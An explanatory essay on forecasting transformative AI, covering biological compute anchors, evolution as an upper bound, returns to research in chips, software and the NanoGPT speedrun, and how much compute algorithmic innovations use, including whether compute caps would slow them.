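Engineers may not need 10^41 FLOP to design a learner, because that figure counts everything that animals' nervous systems did, most of which was moving and feeding. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution. If evolution's compute use were a good guide, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like small jellyfish, but it could beat professional StarCraft players.

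Nor does it follow that any amount between 10^24 and 10^41 is equally likely to be enough. Cotra put most of her probability on estimates in between. Three of them assume a neural network that does about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets useful feedback. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once. One that has to become good at picking up new skills over months, as people do, might need a year of experience for each training example. With roughly one example per parameter, and about 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the cost is:

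10^16 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 s × 3 × 10^14 examples ≈ 10^38 FLOP

This is in effect a way to design a learner by training one, with about a thousandth of the compute of evolution. The weights below are Cotra's probabilities that each estimate is about right.

| Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
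| Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | none given | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution figures had little effect on Cotra's final forecast, which had a median in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander notes that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the hours-or-days estimate is kept. He thinks her date was late mainly because she underestimated the pace of invention. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%.

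Whatever evolution passes on to a newborn has to fit in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Evolution searched over these compact instructions, which grow into large brains, rather than over all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon do the same, because it would take a network with about a million times fewer parameters than usual for the computation it does. She also had some evidence against the genome estimate. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if genome size determined the cost, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a few million dollars, should have been enough to train a small model to pick up new video games as people do. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

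People who study the brain disagree about how much of its design is essential. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI, describes the view that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, making it rather like a learning algorithm already trained on millions of lifetimes. Programmers would then take a long time to catch up. Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He thinks the brain's wiring and the settings of its learning process contain some fine-tuned complexity, but perhaps no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. If he is right, most of the 10^41 FLOP produced nothing that an engineer would need.

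### Evolution as an upper bound

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it too, and fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success shows good designs for intelligence can't be too hard to find, so clever people should be able to find one by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that once computers are fast enough, researchers could rerun evolution on them and get a similar result.

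To test the second version, Shulman and Bostrom worked out how fast a computer would have to be. They gave each of the roughly 10^19 insects alive the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one second of activity. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need:

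10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

Cruder and more detailed models of a neuron widen the range to between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. Over a year, this is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's 10^41 is near the bottom of that range. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not be enough.

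Engineers could do the same search with far less waste. They already have electricity and would not have to evolve the chemistry that powers cells. Evolution keeps repeating mutations that have always been lethal, and much natural selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also often selects against intelligence, because a larger brain burns more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. A designer could select for intelligence alone, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom were sure that such changes would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25. They doubted that this would make the rerun feasible.

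Even if nobody ever reruns evolution, the compute it used gives a ceiling on the compute needed to produce human-level intelligence, because a more careful search should need less than evolution's wasteful one. Anyone who thinks transformative AI would take 10^60 FLOP has to explain why engineers would do so much worse than evolution.

### What if evolution was lucky?

This ceiling assumes that evolution would usually succeed if it were rerun, and its success on Earth is weak evidence for that. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets that have life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and the people there would see that evolution had produced them, just as people would on a planet where intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If intelligence is that rare, then 10^41 FLOP is only enough to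 simulate one lucky attempt, and a computer would have to simulate a vast number of planets to get the same result reliably.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled philosophical question about what you can infer from your own existence. Suppose that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you exist. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for the outcome with more people, so you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Since there are observers whichever way the coin lands, you learn nothing from existing and the odds stay even.

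The self-indication assumption almost fully restores the ceiling. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so our existence makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more likely. Some philosophers object that, by the same reasoning, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you have to look at the details of evolution, because observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved once on their planet, but not that it evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm with a very simple nervous system that lived more than 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from our line. This suggests that evolution can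 get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses and crows, but that doesn't show that the other steps were easy. Nervous systems evolved before these lines separated, so they could still have been a fluke, and no other animal has reached human intelligence. Octopus or crow intelligence might also be of a kind that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't use its skill for anything else.

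The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took over 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of the roughly 5.5 billion for which the planet can support life. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have expected to appear earlier. If it usually took far longer, it would still have taken about this long on the few planets where it evolved at all. Carter therefore thought that intelligent life is probably very rare.

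But the same timing limits how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that takes a hundred both open in a fraction of an hour, and the time left at the end is about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. Earth probably has about a billion years of habitability left, so there can't have been many hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

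Shulman and Bostrom infer that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. They conclude that selection effects weaken the argument but do not refute it, and that the evidence is best for the period after nervous systems appeared. That is probably the important period for AI, because nobody building a neural network has to reinvent the cell, though the early neuron may have subtle features that current models of it lack.

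### An unknown algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks none of these numbers is much use. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and imagined forecasters, he argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the other two, and being wrong about either of those is enough to spoil the prediction.

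His main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. Making the same prediction from the brain's computation looks more sensible only because they know far less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Byrnes makes a related point with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude more work. Counting the brain's operations may similarly overstate the computation needed to do what the brain does.

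Yudkowsky suggests that forecasters who insist on using biology could less badly treat the computation used by evolution and the computation needed to run one brain as ends of a scale. Somebody in 1960 with unlimited computing power and almost no idea how minds work could perhaps have got AGI only by running a huge evolutionary contest between programs, at around 10^43 FLOP. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards that of running one brain, and later inventions should move it further. He still considers both anchors bad, but this version describes the trade-off well. The less people know about designing learners, the more computation they need, and forecasters can't tell from biology how fast that knowledge will grow.

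Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2012 paper, replied that compute deserves most of a forecaster's attention anyway, because it has changed the most. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. A forecaster who knows nothing about the right algorithm can spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. Evolution rules out the highest amounts, and an AGI with less computing power than an insect's brain would be surprising.

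If AGI is equally likely to need any of the 17 orders of magnitude of compute between a human lifetime and evolution, each tenfold increase has about a 6% chance of being the one that is enough. When compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months, so the chance is a little under 4% a year. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years, and the chance would fall below 1% a year. We can therefore conclude, without knowing the algorithm, that AGI is more likely to arrive while spending on compute is rising quickly than in a later period of the same length when growth is slower.

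Shulman's argument has a weak point. Progress in algorithms accumulates, so a constant number of researchers can still produce a lot of it, and slow growth in their number doesn't make their work a minor factor. An even spread also assumes that the compute required is fixed, when it falls with every new idea. He could answer that a forecaster can count effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but then the forecast depends on the rate of invention, which Yudkowsky says nobody can graph.

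Events since then have favoured each of them on different points. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have gone far beyond that, but they also used better methods and a lot of reinforcement learning, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described. Alexander's 2026 review finds that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not come, and that effective compute has held up well as a measure. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

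### Learning and running

Byrnes compares the computation needed to train a mind with the computation needed to run it afterwards. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer then uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio might be "several hundred million" for AI. The ratio for brains is therefore about seven orders of magnitude lower.

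Karnofsky's figure is a projection for a much larger future model, and the ratios for existing models are closer to the human one. GPT-3's training text would take about 3,200 years to read at human speed. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so GPT-3's ratio is about 10,000, or 500 times the human one. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have a ratio of about a million. The ratio is higher for larger models because developers train them on more data.

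Part of the explanation may be that a child doesn't start from nothing. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, the ratio rises from 20 to about 3 × 10^18, and the ratio for language models falls between the two. Byrnes would probably disagree with some of this, since he thinks that evolution supplied a fairly simple learning algorithm and little knowledge.

Shulman's alternative explanation is that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. According to the scaling laws for language models, a network as big as the brain should train for millions of years to make the best use of its size. Early humans could not live that long, for reasons unrelated to learning, so evolution gave them large brains and short childhoods. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is the main reason. People's skills tend to level off, which isn't what one would expect of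 a badly undertrained network, and the cortex probably learns too differently from a Transformer for the same laws to apply.

Byrnes also thinks that the brain stores much less than its size suggests. He first put the amount at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to about 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. Even that is only about one bit for every hundred synapses. He later suggested that the spare capacity helps the brain learn by letting it keep track of many unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence for one of them builds up. The brain may therefore be large relative to what it knows because the extra capacity lets it learn from little experience.

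If machines could learn that way, anyone able to run such a system could also afford to train it. Byrnes estimates that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to match a human brain, and a high-end gaming graphics card from 2023 reaches 8 × 10^13. About 290 of these cards could do twenty years of learning in one month, if the work could be split between them. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like method is what is missing, and expects a sudden jump in ability once somebody finds one.

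## How can the effort of invention be measured?

If Byrnes is right, the date of that jump depends on how much work it takes to find the method. Nobody can count that work the way they count the FLOP in a training run, because invention has no natural unit. Hours of research aren't interchangeable, as FLOP are. An expert gets more done in an hour than a newcomer, and one researcher may quickly see what another has missed for years.

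Ideas are at least as hard to count as effort. In a 2017 working version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economic study of research, Bloom, Jones and colleagues adopt the convention that one idea is whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas means steady exponential growth. Applied to AI, this convention measures the output of research by growth in algorithmic efficiency. It doesn't account for how clever an idea was or how long it took, so effort has to be measured separately.

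### Hours, people, money and depth

Hours of work are the most direct measure of inventive effort. If a paper doesn't report the hours, outsiders can't easily reconstruct them, because a finished program doesn't include the ideas that failed.

Head counts are easier to get, since companies report staff numbers and databases list who wrote each paper. But a head count gives every researcher the same weight, and somebody has to decide whom to include. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, gives the example of chess programs. One could count only the people who work on the best engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The choice matters most in a young field, where the narrow group starts small and often grows much faster than the broad one.

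Measuring effort by spending gives better-paid researchers more weight and can include equipment. Bloom and colleagues divide a field's research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of "effective" researchers the money could have hired. If a growing field takes on less able people, their lower pay gives them less weight. This method suits AI less well because, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so no existing price index fits AI research. They suggest averaging the growth rates of staff, of experiment compute and of the compute that runs AI systems as researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending. This assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly, so that an input's share of spending matches what it contributes.

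Another approach is to grade the ideas themselves by how obvious they are. These grades are a matter of judgement, and they measure effort only if less obvious ideas take more work.

### The idea production function

Economists link effort to results with an idea production function, a formula for how fast new ideas arrive. The usual version comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth:

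g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, g_A is its growth rate, R is current research effort, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. λ may be lower because researchers repeat each other's work or can't divide a problem between them. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the same team slows down as it uses up the easier ideas.

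Now suppose that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. The left side of the formula is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the gain from extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, g_R, while A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

λ × g_R = β × g_A

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

The ratio r is the returns to research. λ and β are hard to measure separately, but r needs only two growth rates.

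For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Take 2.5-fold as the growth of effort. One estimate of progress in pretraining is that efficiency triples each year. The growth rate of something that multiplies by a fixed factor every year is the natural logarithm of that factor, so:

r = ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.10 / 0.92 ≈ 1.2

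For small models, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, estimates of efficiency growth run from about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. With 1.57-fold growth, the returns are less than half as large:

r = ln 1.57 / ln 2.5 = 0.45 / 0.92 ≈ 0.5

Making methods ten times as efficient takes about seven times the research effort if the returns are 1.2, and about a hundred times if they are 0.5. The growth rates of efficiency and effort are both in dispute. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, growing 2.5-fold a year, and two-thirds on chips, growing 3.3-fold. By Cunningham and colleagues' weighted average, its effort grows about threefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the returns are 1.0.

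Whether r is above or below 1 matters most if AI systems take over the research, because better methods would then also supply more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that progress would then fade out if r is below 1, continue at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and speed up if r is above 1, as long as nothing else holds it back. The three examples above, which differ only in measurement choices, give one value of r below 1, one equal to 1 and one above 1.

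### Evidence from chips and the wider economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) use Moore's law as their main example. They found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density grew at a roughly constant 35% a year, each researcher's contribution fell by the same factor. The 2017 version of the study reports the same pattern almost everywhere. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and the growth each researcher produces has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity also fell in crop yields and medicine, though some cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined.

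Chips are an exception among these fields because their returns to research are high. Chip density grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, so r is about 5. In the whole economy, according to Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew 1.4% a year and effort 5.2%, so r is about 0.3. Output per researcher fell faster in chips than in the whole economy because chip firms added researchers so quickly, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to growing demand for better chips. Extra research effort can therefore produce large gains in a field even when its ideas are rapidly getting harder to find.

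The chip figures also change with whom Bloom and colleagues count. Effort rose between 8- and 26-fold, depending on how they treat companies such as IBM, which did many other kinds of research. If they count only Intel, effort rose 347-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Using that figure would cut r to about 2.6.

Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem in the figures for the US economy. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly smoothly from 1948 to 2014, so it is hard to tell whether extra researchers caused the growth or it would have happened anyway. They calculate that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent years would. Their statistical test could not rule out that extra researchers had no effect. Anyone who assumes on other grounds that researchers do matter can still get a fairly firm estimate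 of r, about 0.25, but these data alone give little support to that assumption.

### Returns to software research

Software is closer to AI research than crops or chips are. The best data Erdil and colleagues found were for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing it needed to play equally well. For effort, they used the number of trial versions volunteers tested each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and effort 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4. A model fitted to the full history gives only 0.83.

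The simple division is accurate only if growth is close to steady, and Stockfish's was not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, for example, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. For Stockfish, at least, the data do suggest that effort matters. But another possible explanation is that volunteers ran more tests when the project looked promising.

According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, such frequent data are the exception. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years, and they measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each. The four include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as a budget.

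| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Returns to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Fields with slow progress don't necessarily have low returns to research effort. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but the effort put into them also grew more slowly. The SAT solver estimate is shaky because its two-year doubling time is inferred. An earlier study had found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues gave the algorithms the same doubling time as hardware. All four ranges are wide because each combines a single figure for progress with starting assumptions.

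Later estimates for AI have not narrowed the range much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Growth rates for a whole field cannot show how much effort each idea took or how much it improved results. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives more detail. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight graphics chips. They started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each new record builds on the code of the previous one, and anyone can read the changes.

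In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the first 77 records, which 36 people had set since May 2024. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. METR graded how deep each idea was. A shallow one might only change a setting or update a library, a moderate one takes some expertise, a deep one is new or applies an idea from elsewhere in a way that isn't obvious, and a breakthrough is original research that others adopt widely. METR also recorded where each idea came from:

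| Origin | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7-fold | Switching to a faster library for attention |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0-fold | Connections between layers, borrowed from another network design |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | Muon, a new way to update parameters |

The gains multiply, and 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 is about 32, close to the total. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a gain of about 21-fold, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for the deep ideas and breakthroughs.

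On these figures, depth and payoff seem to be almost opposites. Timing explains part of this. The contest began with code well behind the best existing methods, and most of the first 20 records caught up by importing or adapting known techniques. Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions, but by then there was less left to gain.

A shallow record may also rely on deep work that someone else did. Record 12 sped up training 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention. The tool is sophisticated, but the contributor only had to adopt it.

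METR's figures also count only the time saved in the speedrun. Muon later helped train much larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and the 1.6 includes none of that benefit. Other speedrun ideas may not help models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The records are good evidence that developers can gain a lot by applying known ideas to code that doesn't yet use them, but weak evidence about the value of invention, because most of the gains from imported ideas also began with somebody's invention.

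### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026, METR went back to the speedrun to estimate how much work it takes people to make progress, so that it could compare them with AI agents working on the same code. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records by then, and asked them about six of those records in detail. The contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on changes that cut training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

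For the other records, METR had a language model estimate the hours of work from the code and the discussion around it, which came to about 10 hours for each 1%. The model had underestimated the hours for the six records that the contributors described, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR counted only labour, leaving out the few thousand dollars that each of the two contributors had spent on computing.

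The effort needed for each 1% gain varied widely around the average. A one-line change based on an existing paper took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, or about 4 hours per 1%. Another change took 16 hours, mostly spent on tuning, and gained 0.3%, or about 53 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for individual records were also unreliable. It estimated 7 hours for a small change whose contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting it. METR treats the result as very uncertain, and it also tried $1,000 and $10,000 when it compared people with agents.

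METR saw no sign that a 1% improvement took more effort as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This means β in the idea production function was close to zero over that range. If it stayed there, r would have no upper limit, and a team of fixed size could keep doubling the speed at a steady pace. METR doubts this would last long. The evidence covers a single doubling and rests mostly on the model's guesses.

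The interviews also suggest that counting hours understates the growing difficulty of invention. Both contributors said that good ideas had become scarcer and that the time they needed had not fallen, even though their tools and intuition had improved. If they now get more done in an hour, the same 16 hours represent more effort than before.

The cost did rise about twelvefold at an earlier stage, around record 19 in January 2025. Each 1% took about $200 of work before then and about $2,500 afterward. The rise came at about the time the contributors ran out of known techniques to import.

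### Failed attempts and borrowed ideas

The list of records has survivorship bias, since it contains only ideas that worked. The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record took 25 hours, about 20 of which went on explorations that led nowhere. Another took three days of trying about 30 ideas, one of which worked. The interviews include those hours, but neither they nor the model's estimates include the work of people who tried and never set a record. These people are not among the 38 contributors, so the way the total speed-up is divided among the 38 is weak evidence about how much work is missing. METR nevertheless finds it somewhat reassuring that 10 of the 38 account for 90% of the speed-up, because this suggests that it has not missed the work of a large group.

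Even the hours that contributors report may be incomplete. One estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun in general, which he did not assign to any particular record. Spread over his 18 records, this comes to about 28 hours each. The two contributors reported an average of 24 hours for the six records, so counting this time would roughly double the effort per record.

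The effort behind borrowed ideas is even harder to count. In METR's estimates, an imported change took about 2 hours of work for each 1% gained, and an invented one took about eight times as much. The 2 hours cover only the work of using the idea. METR's total leaves out the work other people did to invent it, often years earlier.

Estimates for AI as a whole have the same omission. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that counts of papers miss ideas from other fields, and that counts of AI companies' own staff and compute miss research done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues argue that the omission doesn't undermine their conclusion about chips, because borrowed ideas would make chip researchers look more productive, and they found the opposite.

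Leaving out research done outside AI companies could change the answer. The companies started small and have hired quickly, so their staff may have grown much faster than the wider community whose ideas they use. If total relevant research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, the estimated returns would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 in the worked example where efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and from 0.5 to 1.1 in the one where it grows 1.57-fold.

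## How much compute does it take to invent an algorithm?

METR's figure of 16 hours for each 1% gain leaves out the compute the speedrun contributors used. That compute can be measured in FLOP, but the total depends on whose experiments are included. The research papers behind 36 improvements in pretraining describe experiments that add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2024 alone, OpenAI probably used several hundred times as much on work other than its final training runs.

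### Counting from published papers

The 36 improvements come from a catalogue by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He started from two strong models whose developers had described their training in detail: Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed the pretraining techniques that these models and their predecessors used, rather than the most cited ones. For each technique, he added up the compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second), though he could find this for only 23 of the 36.

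| Innovation | What it does | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the contents of memory among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Context parallelism (2023) | Splits very long texts among many chips | 10^21 | 400,000 |
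| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Barnett needed both measures because some inventions take a lot of hardware but hardly any computation. Chips that train a model together used to hold duplicate copies of much of the data needed to update its parameters. ZeRO divides this data among them, which makes room for a larger model. Dividing the data doesn't change the result of the calculation, so the inventors only had to run a few steps on a lot of chips, rather than train a model to the end. Byte-pair encoding, by contrast, changes what a model learns, so its inventors had to train translation systems with it and compare the results.

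Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP. Eight are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, and the ninth is a software tool for splitting text into tokens. Among the other 27, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation also roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew faster still, at 4.2-fold a year, so the published experiments became smaller relative to the models of their time.

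### Would a cap on compute stop invention?

Barnett built the catalogue to find out whether limiting compute would also slow the invention of algorithms. A government might limit how much compute anyone can use to prevent dangerous AI, but better algorithms would weaken the limit by letting developers do more with the compute they were allowed. The limit might slow the invention of those algorithms, since that takes compute too.

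He considers two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap would give each developer a budget, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Cloud companies or counters built into the chips could enforce it. A hardware cap would limit the chips a developer can own. For example, a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would allow five H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. He counts how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps.

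Even a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations, and a cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. A FLOP cap at GPT-3's training compute would have ruled out only multi-token prediction. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws. He also doubts that American controls on chip exports will slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for it.

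Half of the innovations in the catalogue used less than 10^21 FLOP, but the share fell from 15 of 22 before 2023 to three of 14 since then. Those three were all more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic. A cap at 10^21 FLOP would have allowed most of the earlier work and blocked most of the later work, at least as the researchers carried it out. Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and those that use a non-negligible amount of FLOP will use a median of 10^24. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

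The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result because the hardware used for 13 of the innovations is unknown. Ten of those 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s running at full speed would need at least two weeks to do that much computation, and about five months to do 10^23 FLOP. A patient team could wait that long, but the inventors probably used more hardware.

Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett counts all innovations equally, whether they cut training compute by 1% or by a factor of ten. He suggests that later researchers could estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation and compare it with the cost of developing it.

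### Why the published totals mislead

As with the Transformer, Barnett's totals leave out failed and unreported experiments and the earlier work each idea built on. For example, the figure for FlashAttention includes none of the compute used to develop the Transformer, even though there would have been little demand for faster attention without it.

The totals also don't always include the compute used to find out whether an idea still works in a much larger model. The original experiments on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek later used more, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to test the method for its own models. Developers can't always avoid such tests, because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.

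The choice of models may lower the figures further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of their research at the largest scale and keep many of the results secret, so Barnett could not count innovations that appear only in their models. He also left out post-training.

On the other hand, the inventors may have used more compute than they needed. Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute the inventions required. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their compute. If it were capped, they would probably run smaller experiments, give up sooner on unpromising ones and choose problems that need less compute. A typical paper also includes some runs done after the discovery, such as the extra variants in the Transformer paper.

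The sizes of both errors are unknown. Barnett suggests asking researchers how much compute they actually used for each unit they reported, which would at least help correct the totals for failed and unreported experiments.

### What whole laboratories spend

Spending figures include compute used on failed attempts. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 listed that year's compute spending as $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for running models for users. They listed another $1 billion for research, which was that year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

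Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. This window allows for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, it would have cost about $350 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The $5 billion is uncertain because the documents included a projection for the last three months of 2024, but OpenAI's revenue and losses that year suggest that it is roughly right.

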